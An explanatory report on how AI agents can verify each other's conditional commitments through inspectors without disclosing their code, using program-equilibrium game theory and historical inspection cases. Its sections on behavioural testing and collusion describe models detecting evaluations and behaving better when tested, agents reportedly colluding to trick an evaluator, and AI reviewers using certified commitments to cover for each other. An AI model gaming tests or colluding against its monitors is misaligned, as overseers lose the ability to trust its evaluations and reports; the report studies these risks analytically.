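# Third-party verification of AI agents' commitments without disclosing their full policies

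## How programs that read each other can cooperate, and what the reading gives away

A conditional commitment is a binding rule that makes one party's action depend on what the other party has committed to, such as "I cooperate if you do." The game-theory paper *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives two everyday examples: a shop's promise to match any competitor's price, and a legal contract, which each side undertakes to honour on condition that the other does. Software agents can back a commitment in a way that people cannot, by giving each other their source code so that each can check that the other's rule is really there. Game theorists have studied this arrangement since the 1980s and have shown that it lets selfish players cooperate where they otherwise would not.

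Source code reveals much more than the commitment. One proposed solution is third-party verification, in which an inspector (a person, a firm, sealed hardware or a cryptographic protocol) examines the code and discloses only whether it contains the commitment. The value of this verdict depends on what the commitment does for the two sides, which theorists usually work out using one small game.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

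Two players each choose, once and at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives their payoffs, the row player's first.

| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

T is the temptation to defect (5), R is the reward for mutual cooperation (3), P is the punishment for mutual defection (1) and S is the "sucker's payoff" (0). *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) defines any game with T > R > P > S as having the same structure.

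If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the column player defects, the row player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. The row player does better by defecting either way, and the same holds for the column player. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone. Both get 1, when both could have had 3 by cooperating. Promises do not help, because a player who promises to cooperate still gains 2 by defecting if the other cooperates.

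### Three programs that cooperate

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) has players submit programs instead of moves, and each program can read the other's text before choosing a move. His example is two programmers deciding whether to open some private disk space to public use. A program equilibrium is a set of such programs from which no player gains by submitting a different one. It is an ordinary Nash equilibrium of the larger game of choosing which program to submit.

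The simplest program that cooperates in equilibrium checks whether the other program's text is identical to its own, then cooperates if it is and defects if it isn't. If both players submit this program, each gets 3. A player who submits anything else against it meets defection and gets at most 1. Howard and McAfee each described such a program in the 1980s, as *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) points out.

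Tennenholtz proved a more general result with the same device. Programs can sustain in equilibrium any outcome that gives each player at least what that player could secure if everyone else tried to punish them, which is 1 in this game. These outcomes can be lopsided. Suppose one player's program always cooperates, the other's cooperates 60% of the time, and each defects if the other side submits any other program. The full cooperator earns 1.8 on average and the partial cooperator 3.8, and neither gains by switching programs. The equilibrium would hold even if the partial cooperator cooperated only a third of the time, because the full cooperator would still earn 1. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. Reading code therefore makes cooperation possible, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the players will cooperate or that the terms will be fair.

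In practice, the copy program is brittle. A stray comment or a different programming language breaks the match, so the players have to agree on the exact text beforehand. Two communities that each wrote their own version would always defect against each other.

A second design looks at what the other program does. It searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects if it does not. No opponent can take advantage of this proof program, provided that its proof system proves only true statements, because it never cooperates without a proof that the other side will. Two copies of the program cooperate with each other, although each seems to wait for a proof about the other, so one might expect both searches to fail and both copies to defect. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded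 Agents*, reports that he had seen dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists face this question and that all of them, himself included, got it wrong at first. Barasz and colleagues proved that the copies cooperate when they have unlimited time, using a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Critch proved it for programs that search only proofs up to a fixed length, once that length is large enough. Duclaux and colleagues have since had a computer check the result.

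The proof program is indifferent to spacing, comments and language, which makes it a much better citizen than the copy program. It has weaknesses of its own:

- It cooperates with programs that cooperate unconditionally, and so takes 3 where a selfish player could take 5. Barasz and colleagues repaired this with a more suspicious version, which also demands a proof that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects.
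- The direction of the search matters. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, also describe the mirror image, a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. It looks the friendlier of the two, yet two copies of it defect against each other. Against the original proof program it cooperates and meets defection, as Duclaux and colleagues proved for their proof system, so it gets 0 and the original gets 5.
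- Nobody yet knows how long the proofs have to be in practice. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, lists this as an open problem.
- If the opponent is a large neural network, proving anything about its output may be impossible, an objection that Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, raise in favour of a third design.

That third design runs the other program and copies its move. If it always does this, two such programs simulate each other without end. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) fixes the problem by having the program cooperate outright with a small probability ε and simulate the rest of the time. When two such programs meet, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on until one of them cooperates outright. Every earlier program in the chain copies that move, so both players always cooperate.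 At ε = 0.05, the chain averages 19 simulations.

With these payoffs, no deviation is profitable as long as ε is at most one third. A program that always defects gets 5 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, for an expected payoff of 1 + 4ε, or 1.2 at ε = 0.05. Defecting only some of the time does better than that, but still worse than always cooperating. If a program cooperates with probability p, its opponent cooperates with probability q = ε + (1 − ε)p, and the program's expected payoff is 1 + 4q − p − pq. When ε is at most one third, this payoff rises with p until it reaches 3 at p = 1.

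The simulating program is easy to write and works on opponents whose inner workings nobody understands. It loses a little to a program that always defects, which exploits it in the ε cases, and like the basic proof program it cooperates with unconditional cooperators. The simple version breaks down with three players because each program has to simulate two others. Every simulation then starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, so for small ε the simulations may never end. Cooper and colleagues solved this by giving all the programs a shared sequence of random numbers, which lets them recover essentially the full range of equilibria in Tennenholtz's theorem. They also proved that no simulation-based program can recover all of that range without shared randomness.

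### What the reading gives away

Each of these programs receives its opponent's whole text but uses only one fact about the opponent. The copy program checks whether the two texts match, and the other two work out the opponent's move in a single game.

The copy program gives away the least, because the other side already holds any text that passes its check. It is no use to agents with private information in their code, because two agents that store different secrets no longer match. The simulating program probably gives away the most of the three, because it needs a runnable copy of the other agent, and whoever holds that copy can also test it in any other situation.

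Letting others read an agent's code can reveal its owner's private information, such as its strength, its costs or what it would pay, which game theorists call the player's type. If a purchasing agent's code contains the highest price its owner will accept, 900, a seller who reads the code will ask for 900. The programs above avoid this problem only because both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma already know all the payoffs. DiGiovanni and Clifton described their 2023 paper, *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, as the first study of program equilibrium under private information. It appeared almost two decades after Tennenholtz's paper.

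According to an argument from 2017, an agent has even more reason to hide its capitulation threshold, the level above which it gives in to threats. Refusing to give in can hurt the agent at the time but helps it in the long run, because people stop making threats. Almost no one should refuse without limit, though. If someone credibly threatens to destroy the planet unless you pay £100, you should pay. Such exceptions do little harm, since very large threats are hard to make and therefore rare. An agent does best if it has a reputation for never giving in but is privately willing to give in above some level. Anyone who reads its code learns that level and can get what they want with one threat just above it.

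Publishing the threshold hurts an agent only when its rivals could carry out a threat large enough to reach it. If the threshold is higher than any threat they could carry out, publishing it would help the agent, because they would see no point in trying. An agent cannot always know whether its threshold is within their reach.

More generally, reading an agent's code can reveal flaws to exploit. The 2017 argument uses the example of an agent that computes for a fixed number of steps before it acts. An adversary who knows the number can construct a situation just complicated enough to produce a bad decision. An agent's test for whom to cooperate with can also be exploited. In episode *49* of AXRP (2026), a podcast about AI safety research, Caspar Oesterheld, the researcher behind the simulating program, recalled an early tournament of code-reading programs. Many entrants checked whether the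 opponent's code contained particular words. The winner, as he remembered it, contained the words and defected anyway.

Letting others read a program can also give away trade secrets. Programs already trade against each other on stock exchanges, and Oesterheld explained that their owners do not publish them because trading is close to a zero-sum game and they do not want competitors to know how the bots work. For an agent built on a trained model, disclosing the policy would mean disclosing the model's weights, which may be its developer's most valuable asset.

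Recent work has started to treat full disclosure as unrealistic. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) write that requiring agents to reveal their commitment strategies or source code "may be impractical". In their scheme, each agent announces only its proposed action for the current situation, the agents then vote on the joint plan, and the plan binds them if all agree. Duclaux and colleagues call full transparency a strong assumption and point out that in most practical settings one side can at best query the other's model from outside.

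Secrecy matters more to some parties than to others. Auctioneers publish their rules, and governments publish their constitutions, because they want to be predictable. Levine warns of another risk of mutual transparency, unrelated to losing secrets, which is that agents able to read each other could collude against the people they act for in ways humans could not detect. An inspector does not remove that risk, because a verdict good enough to support cooperation would support collusion just as well.

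### Inspectors and mediators

An inspector only reports. Michael Dixon, a researcher at Los Alamos National Laboratory, illustrates the idea with the *Where's Waldo?* picture books, in which children race to find one small figure in a crowded scene. A child who has found Waldo and wants to prove it without pointing can whisper the location to a parent whom all the children trust. The parent then confirms that the child is right. The other children learn only that the child has found Waldo, and they keep searching.

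Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz studied mediators that players can choose to authorise to move on their behalf. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a mediator can announce that it will cooperate for both players if both hand over their moves, and that if only one does, it will defect for that player. If the other player has handed over their move, doing the same earns 3 and refusing earns at most 1. If the other player has not, handing over leaves the player no worse off, because the mediator defects just as the player would have done alone. The mediator only has to know who has signed up, so it doesn't need to read anybody's code. Zhu and colleagues describe a weaker form in which the mediator recommends a move and each agent may ignore it.

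Mediation therefore deals well with the secrecy problem, at least in this game, but each player has to give up control of its move, and someone has to build a mediator that can act in the given setting. Such a mediator may be easy to build for bidding in an auction and much harder for a negotiation that lasts weeks. With an inspector, the agents keep control of their moves, but a verdict describes a program only at the moment of inspection, so something else has to guarantee that the same program plays the game.

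### Terms and tools

The *property* is the precise statement about a program that an inspector checks. "This program cooperates with every program that cooperates with it" at least has a definite meaning, while "this agent is cooperative" is too vague to check.

The *verdict* is the inspector's report on that property, usually a single bit, pass or fail, which the other side receives instead of the code. The verdict is a false pass if the inspector passes a program that lacks the property, and a false fail if the inspector fails a program that has it.

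*Binding* is the guarantee that the program inspected is the program that later acts. Without it, an agent could submit a cooperative program for inspection and run a different one in the game. This cannot happen in Tennenholtz's model, where the program that is read is by definition the program that runs.

A *cryptographic commitment* is a message that fixes a hidden value so that the sender cannot change it later. An agent could publish a commitment to its code before a game and open it afterwards to show which code it had committed to. Unlike a commitment in game theory, a cryptographic commitment ties the sender only to a piece of data and does not by itself constrain how the sender behaves.

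A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In Dixon's picture-book example, it replaces the parent, and he compares it to using a notary "without the notary". The statement could be that a hidden program has a certain property.

*Homomorphic encryption* lets someone compute on data without decrypting it. The result is also encrypted, and only the key holder can decrypt it. The 2017 argument about threats ended with a proposal to run an inspector's check on an encrypted copy of an agent's code, and a caveat that the method required far too much computation at the time.

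An *enclave*, or trusted execution environment, is a sealed region of a processor whose contents the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Two agents could send their code into one, run an agreed check there, and release only the verdict. The hardware can also sign a statement, called an attestation, of exactly which code the enclave is running. Anyone who relies on that signature is trusting the chip's manufacturer.

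## How much a verdict must reveal to support cooperation

A verdict gives players some information about each other, but less than their full code would. Duclaux and colleagues modeled this kind of partial information and found that some forms of it are no more useful than having no information.

### Beliefs instead of code

In the model, each player submits a program from a fixed, finite list that both players know. Each program receives a belief, which gives the probability that the opponent submitted each program on the list. It does not receive the text of the opponent's program. A *transparency map* is the rule that determines this belief for each program the opponent might submit.

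If the map always puts probability 1 on the opponent's actual program, the model is the same as full code reading. If it gives the same belief whatever the opponent submits, programs get no information about their opponents, and choosing a program amounts to choosing a move. In this model, a "pass" verdict is a belief that spreads all the probability over the programs that would pass.

Earlier work mostly treated what players can see of each other as fixed. Duclaux and colleagues treat it as something a designer chooses, which suits third-party verification, since whoever sets up an inspection decides what it will disclose.

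### Undetectable deviations

Suppose a player could change what their program does without changing what the opponent sees. The opponent's program would then respond exactly as before, and the player could defect at no cost. Duclaux and colleagues make this precise. Write τ(π) for the belief that the opponent's program receives when the player submits program π. The player has *undetectable deviations* if, for every program π they might submit, every belief μ their own program might receive and every move x, the list contains a program ρ such that:

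- τ(ρ) = τ(π), so the opponent cannot tell ρ from π;
- ρ plays x when it receives μ.

One theorem is that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of the pure program equilibria (those in which neither player picks a program at random) are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

To prove this, suppose two programs are in equilibrium and lead to moves a and b. If some other move x earned the first player more against b, that player could submit a program that plays x and looks the same to the opponent. The opponent's program would receive the same belief and still play b, so the first player would gain by switching, which contradicts equilibrium. Therefore a must be a best reply to b, and by the same argument b is a best reply to a. Conversely, for any Nash equilibrium of the original game,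 two programs that play its moves whatever they receive are also in equilibrium. Neither player gains by switching, because a switch doesn't change what the other program does.

The first half of the argument applies to each player separately. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player whose deviations are undetectable must defect in every pure equilibrium. The other player then defects too, because defecting guarantees at least 1 and cooperating would yield 0. Checking only one of the two agents therefore cannot support cooperation in this game, however thorough the check.

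The theorem identifies information that is useless, but does not guarantee that any other information will produce cooperation. It is also an open question whether more information always preserves the equilibria that less information supported, because a program may behave differently when it receives a different input, as Duclaux and colleagues point out.

### One bit can be enough

In the following example, which is original to this report, a program is a table with two entries: what to play if the opponent's verdict is "pass" and what to play if it is "fail". There are four such programs.

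| Program | Plays on "pass" | Plays on "fail" | Its own verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | C | C | pass |
| Reciprocator | C | D | pass |
| Contrarian | D | C | fail |
| Defector | D | D | fail |

Each player submits a program, and the inspector announces a verdict on each. It passes a program if the program's entry for "pass" is C. Each program then plays its entry for the other's verdict. We assume for now that the inspector makes no mistakes and that the inspected program is the one that plays. The payoffs used earlier give the following game, with the row player's payoff first.

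| | Cooperator | Reciprocator | Contrarian | Defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperator** | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |
| **Reciprocator** | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Contrarian** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defector** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two Reciprocators get 3 each. If one switches to Cooperator, it still gets 3, but if it switches to Contrarian or Defector, it fails the inspection, the other player defects, and it gets 1. Two Reciprocators are therefore in equilibrium. The only other pure equilibrium is two Defectors, who get 1 each. The argument depends only on mutual cooperation beating mutual defection, so it holds in every Prisoner's Dilemma.

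Cooperators earn as much as Reciprocators, so players can drift towards unconditional cooperation at no loss. This makes the equilibrium vulnerable, because a Defector gets 5 against a Cooperator. If a share q of opponents are Reciprocators and the rest are Cooperators, a Defector earns 5 − 4q on average. That is more than 3 only if q is below one half, so cooperation is safe as long as at least half of the opponents would punish a failed inspection.

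The inspector can decide whether a program passes by checking one entry in one table, without knowing which other programs pass. The definition is therefore not circular, even though it depends on how a program treats programs that pass. A definition like "pass a program if it will cooperate with this opponent" would be circular. For two Reciprocators, passing both would be consistent because both would then play C, but so would failing both, because both would then play D. For a Reciprocator and a Contrarian, no pair of verdicts would be consistent, because the Reciprocator would deserve a pass exactly when the Contrarian passed, and the Contrarian exactly when the Reciprocator failed. The proof program described earlier needed Löb's theorem to get out of a similar loop, whereas here each program reacts to a label that the inspector has already fixed.

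So one bit about each player supports cooperation while keeping much of the player's program secret. A pass does not reveal whether the program is a Cooperator or a Reciprocator, so an opponent cannot tell in advance whether it would be safe to exploit. This protects an agent that would never punish anyone, much as hiding a capitulation threshold protects an agent that has one. A larger program could have any price limits and costs, provided that it plays C on "pass".

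The same method works for the unequal bargains in Tennenholtz's theorem, such as the one where one player always cooperates and the other cooperates 60% of the time. The inspector passes a program if it plays its agreed part when the other program passes, and each player submits a program that does this and also defects when the other fails. A player who switches to a different program that passes still plays the agreed part, and one whose program fails gets at most 1, which is less than either player earns under the bargain. The verdict is still one bit, but the property being checked now includes the terms of the bargain, so the players must agree on them before any inspection.

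### A bit about who made the program

Suppose that the inspector certifies only the developer. Two developers, A and B, each sell all four tables, so the list has eight programs, and the entries now refer to "made by A" and "made by B". If both players submit A's program that cooperates with A's programs and defects against B's, each gets 3. But either player could switch to A's program that always defects and get 5, because the verdict would still be "made by A" and the opponent would still cooperate.

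Both players have undetectable deviations here, because each developer sells a program for every move a player might want to make. By the theorem, mutual defection is then the only possible outcome. Yet this verdict discloses exactly as much as the verdict about conduct, since each supplies one of the three bits needed to identify a program among eight. Only the verdict about conduct supports cooperation, so cooperation depends on which bit the inspector releases.

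Knowing an agent's developer would help if it predicted the agent's behaviour. If A sold only the program that cooperates with A's programs and defects against B's, "made by A" would serve the same purpose as "pass". But A would have to prevent customers from changing the program, which is hard for agents built on language models because customers routinely give them new instructions. Duclaux and colleagues mention agents that know little more about each other than that they come from the same company or model family, which seems likely to be common in practice.

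### Testing the behaviour

An inspector could also run a program on chosen inputs and watch what it does, without looking inside. In the four-program game, the inspector can give the program "pass" and see whether it plays C. This works as well as reading the table, because the program's only input is the verdict, so it cannot behave differently in the test than in the game.

Duclaux and colleagues illustrate undetectable deviation with a player whose program is checked on test inputs. If the program behaves well on all of them, the player can change its behaviour on every other input without the opponent noticing. Testing deters cheating only if the program cannot tell test inputs from the inputs it meets in the game. An AI agent gets much more than one bit of input, including messages, files and tool responses, and any of these may show whether the situation is real.

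The number of tests an inspector needs depends on how often the agent mistakes a test for the real game. In an invented example, suppose an agent plays C when it thinks it is being tested and D when it thinks the game is real. It recognises the real game half the time and mistakes one test in a hundred for the real game. Against a Reciprocator it earns 4 on average if it passes and 0.5 if it fails, while an honest agent earns 3. After a single test its expected payoff is about 3.97. If its mistakes are independent, the inspector needs 34 tests to bring that payoff below 3, and about 340 if the agent mistakes only one test in a thousand. If the agent never makes this mistake, no number of tests is enough.

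Language models are already fairly good at spotting tests. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed twelve models 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use. Depending on the model, a random test transcript was rated as more test-like than a random real one 76% to 89% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families. The wording of the question and the model that had written the transcripts both affected the scores, and Li and colleagues corrected for both. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier could also separate test prompts from real ones using the internal activations of every model studied. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research found the ability to spot tests in two Chinese models,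 Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Recognising a test matters here only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on that is more mixed:

- OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety research group, edited the written reasoning of models in a 2025 study. Removing the thought that the situation was a test made covert rule-breaking more common, and adding it made such behaviour rarer, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*.
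- A blogger, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment with a tempting shortcut. The model took it in 34% of runs, but in only 7% once a line at the top of the prompt mentioned that this was a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the line made almost no difference (57% and 53%). The work took a couple of days, and its author calls it very tentative.
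- Anthropic's own audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 found internal signs in 43% of transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how the behaviour changed, or even in which direction.

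An agent may keep its commitments less often in a test than in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by two OpenAI researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, who compared six models on a test of whether they respect warnings with the same models in similar real coding work. The models' reasoning mentioned being tested in 57–84% of test cases and 5–23% of real ones. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Much seems to have depended on what purpose a model inferred for the test. Models succeeded in 61% of attempts where they identified the purpose correctly, and in 23% of those where they took it for a test of resistance to malicious instructions. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, but if the result holds up, testing an agent's commitments would produce false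 fails as well as false passes.

Two findings support testing. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that did better on the warnings test also tended to do better in real use, so the test still helped to rank them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that on most of the developer's safety tests, Beam mentioned being tested no more often than in normal use. The report also rightly warns that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

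Better tests may not solve the problem for commitments. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) argues that some tests may unavoidably look like tests, because they involve high-stakes tasks that models probably do not yet perform in real use. A promise matters most in such situations, where an agent would gain a lot by breaking it. An agent applying for a certificate would usually also know that the inspection comes before the game, which is a strong hint about when to behave. A good test record is still some evidence about an agent, but much weaker evidence than the verdict in the four-program game.

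### How cooperation grows with information

If inspectors usually leave some doubt, it matters how much doubt they can leave before cooperation fails. Duclaux and colleagues simulated this with eight programs playing a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. The programs are an unconditional cooperator, an unconditional defector, the proof program, its mirror image, and four programs that simulate how the opponent treats simple stand-ins, such as a program that always cooperates.

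They let populations of these programs evolve under *replicator dynamics*, in which programs meet at random and those that earn more than average become more common. When programs could read each other's full code, all 1,000 random starting populations ended in complete cooperation, even though mutual defection is still an equilibrium. The proof program survived in every run. In 955 runs, so did the unconditional cooperator and a program that treats its opponent as that opponent treats an unconditional cooperator. Similarly, in the four-program game, unconditional cooperators can persist as long as enough of their neighbours punish defection.

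The researchers then blurred the information by giving each program a belief concentrated on programs similar to its true opponent. They measured similarity either by how often two programs make different moves against the same opponents or by how far their source code differs. A program cooperated if its belief gave enough probability to opponents it would cooperate with under full transparency. They call the required probability the program's caution, so a program with caution 0.8 needs to be 80% sure. They measured transparency as the fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removes.

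Each level of caution had a threshold at or above which every simulated population reached full cooperation. Below that threshold, no equilibrium was fully cooperative.

| Caution | Threshold, similarity by behaviour | Threshold, similarity by code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency rose. With behavioural information and caution at 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but every population cooperated at 0.48. Below the thresholds, nearly all populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges where they cycled without settling and cooperated about a fifth of the time.

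A verdict can support cooperation while revealing less than these thresholds suggest. Below full transparency, the simulations' blurred beliefs give every program some probability, so a program that insists on certainty cannot cooperate. A correct verdict on the right property gives certainty about the one fact that matters and leaves everything else hidden. In the eight-program example with two developers, "pass" supports cooperation between fully cautious programs at a transparency of one third, while "made by A" supports none at the same level. The simulations are a better guide to agents that have only a general impression of each other.

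They also depend on the unsolved mathematical question of whether a program can prove, within its own length limit, that another program's search of the same length will fail. The main results assume that it cannot. If it can, 959 of the 1,000 populations still reach full cooperation when programs can read each other's full code, and the other 41 remain stuck in defection. But under partial transparency, the more cautious programs no longer have a single threshold. Cooperation becomes possible in some ranges of low transparency, disappears, and returns at higher levels, so more transparency would not always help.

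### When cooperation is collusion

Several AI safety proposals have models check one another. In one, two models debate in front of a judge and point out flaws in each other's arguments. In another, one model monitors another's work. If each model has an incentive to report the other, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and mutual cooperation means that neither reports anything. Duclaux and colleagues therefore take their simulations' finding that transparency promotes cooperation as a warning that designers should control how much AI agents can learn about each other. As a sign that the concern is practical, they cite reports that OpenAI agents worked together in 2026 to trick an evaluator, and that some ended their own runs to obtain information for others.

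A verdict could support such collusion between two AI reviewers that are each rewarded for reporting the other's mistakes. If C stands for keeping quiet, the payoff table is the same as before, and so is the property to certify, which now means "keeps quiet about any reviewer that passes". An inspector that certifies whatever property its clients name would certify this one, and each reviewer could then safely cover for the other. The reviewers would need only the bit, but the people relying on the reviews would learn nothing from it unless they also knew what property it stood for. Inspectors would need rules about which properties they will certify, and the verdicts and their definitions should probably be open to the people the agents work for.

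Secrecy between agents helps overseers prevent them from cooperating. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it is enough that one of the two agents can deviate undetected, so an overseer might read both agents' code while preventing either from learning how the other behaves. The table suggests that this secrecy must be thorough. At a caution of 0.5, information about code similarity that removed 7% of the uncertainty, about a fifth of a bit, was enough for full cooperation. Secrecy also works only in single encounters, because players who meet repeatedly can sustain cooperation without access to each other's code. Duclaux and colleagues expect transparency to support cooperation between frontier language models too, but their evidence comes from toy programs, and they leave closing that gap to future work.

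## Three human inspections of secrets and claims

The inspector in the four-program game makes no mistakes, has no stake in the result and discloses only the verdict. Human inspectors have failed to meet each of these standards, and a few of their failures are unusually well documented.

### Goethe's sealed price

In January 1797 Johann Wolfgang von Goethe offered his epic poem *Hermann and Dorothea* to the Berlin publisher Vieweg. He proposed to write his price on a note, seal it and leave it with a third man, Counsel Böttiger. Vieweg would then say what he was willing to pay. If he offered less than the price in the note, Goethe would take the note back unopened and there would be no deal. If he offered more, Böttiger would open the note and Vieweg would pay only the sum written there. Goethe's price was 1,000 talers, three to four times what other popular authors were usually paid.

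Moldovanu and Tietzel (1998), in *Goethe's Second-Price Auction*, point out that these are the rules of a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The price in Goethe's note serves as the second bid. A bidder does best by offering exactly what the item is worth to him. Suppose the poem is worth 1,500 talers to Vieweg. Offering 1,200 can't lower the price already in the note, and it loses him a profitable deal if that price is 1,300. Offering 1,800 only adds deals in which he pays more than 1,500. So he should offer 1,500, and Goethe then learns what his work is worth to a publisher.

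Moldovanu and Tietzel argue that this was the point of the scheme. Germany then consisted of 314 principalities without copyright, and successful books attracted pirate editions, so publishers kept their sales figures secret. Goethe complained in an 1828 letter that the author is "totally in the dark". Openly demanding 1,000 talers would have earned him just as much, but Vieweg would have answered only yes or no. The note would also have kept Goethe's price secret if the deal had fallen through. Goethe never explained his motives, and Holler and Klose-Ullmann (2020), in *Goethe's Price Games, Auctions, and Other Surprises*, caution that we do not know whether he had the result about honest bidding in mind.

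The scheme needed a third party because a secret price does not bind the person who set it. If Goethe had kept the note, he could have heard an offer of 1,500 and claimed he had written 1,499. Vieweg, if given the note, could have read the price before making his offer. Böttiger's job was to keep the price fixed and hidden, as a cryptographic commitment does for data.

Böttiger did only the first half. He wrote to Vieweg as a friend, mentioned what he knew of Goethe's fees from other publishers, and added, "you cannot bid under 200 Friedrichs d'or". That was exactly 1,000 talers. Vieweg offered that sum, and Goethe, who knew nothing of the letter, accepted.

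The leak kept Goethe from learning Vieweg's valuation, but it didn't change the price, because any sufficient offer would have brought Goethe 1,000 talers. Zheng (2016), in *Goethe's secret reserve price*, builds an objection to the standard reading on this feature of the payment rule. Vieweg saved no money, but he could keep his valuation private, which is worth something to anyone who expects to bargain again. An honest offer might have led Goethe to ask for much more next time, although Vieweg could hardly have known in 1797 how well the poem would sell. He made an estimated 2,600 talers from the first edition alone, and by 1830 he had printed at least 20,000 further copies without telling Goethe.

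Goethe had no good way to tell whether Böttiger had betrayed him, because the same offer could have come by coincidence. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2026), which describes Böttiger as Goethe's personal lawyer, treats the episode as a reason not to rely on trusted mediators and proposes a cryptographic replacement. The purchasing agent with a limit of 900 in its code is in much the same position as Goethe. An inspector who reads the whole program knows the limit and could give it away in one short message to the seller.

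Three decades later Goethe got around the problem without a confidant. When the press reported his plan to publish his collected works, 36 publishers made bids, and he accepted 60,000 talers from Cotta. Moldovanu and Tietzel estimate Cotta's profit at around 70,000 talers over twelve years, so Goethe received nearly half of the total, compared with about a quarter for the first edition of *Hermann and Dorothea*. With enough bidders, competition can reveal a valuation without anyone having to keep a secret.

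### The information barrier

Nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia have limited deployed strategic weapons, whose numbers inspectors can check by counting silos, submarines and bombers. A treaty that covered warheads in storage, or on their way to dismantlement, would need inspectors to check the warheads themselves. The owner, known as the host, presents an object as a warhead, and the inspector wants to be sure that it isn't a dummy and that the host hasn't removed any plutonium. A measurement good enough to settle this would also reveal the warhead's design, which the host must protect because it could help others build weapons or find weaknesses in the host's own.

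The usual proposal is an *information barrier*, a sealed unit that measures the object, analyses the data internally and shows only a green or a red light. In Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012)

Each side must check such a unit before trusting it. The host has to *certify* it, which means making sure that the secrets inside can't get out. The inspector has to *authenticate* it, which means making sure that it works as designed and that the light reflects a real measurement. Authentication is hard because the unit will probably stay with the host between inspections, and the host could rig it to show green for anything.

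The two checks conflict. The more freely the inspector can open and examine the unit, the more the host has to fear that she will copy or plant something. Extra safeguards make the unit more complicated, and so harder for both sides to check.

The two sides must also agree on what the green light means. It can mean that the object has certain *attributes*, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. Attributes are easy to state, but a host who knows the threshold also knows exactly which fakes will pass. The light can instead mean that the object matches a *template* taken from a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine. Template comparison is much harder to fool, but it requires far more sensitive data.

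### A measurement with nothing to hide

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, *Nature*, 2014) proposes a way to compare warheads without recording the sensitive data. It relies on bubble detectors, small containers of superheated droplets in which passing neutrons leave bubbles that people can count afterwards. The detectors contain no electronics for the host to rig or the inspector to tap.

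Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, set out the procedure, which in outline runs as follows:

1. The inspector picks a reference warhead at random from a deployment site, where a dummy is unlikely. Both sides seal it and the test object in containers and track them to the inspection site.
2. The two sides agree on a number, N, the bubble count that a detector would show if nothing stood between it and the neutron source.
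3. The inspector announces the angles and detector positions that she wants.
4. The host, who knows the design, works out how many bubbles a real warhead would produce at each position. In private, he preloads each detector with the number missing from N, and covers the detectors so that nobody can read the preloads.
5. He hands over two sets of detectors, and the inspector decides which set goes behind the reference warhead and which behind the test object.
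6. Both sides expose the objects to the neutron beam and count the bubbles. If the objects match, every detector shows N, apart from random noise.

As an invented example, suppose that N is 1,000 and a real warhead adds 400 bubbles at some position. The host preloads 600, so the total comes to 1,000, give or take about 32. The inspector already knew to expect 1,000, so the total tells her nothing about the warhead. She learns nothing from the noise either, because the preload has its own random noise and the total varies just as it would with no object in the beam.

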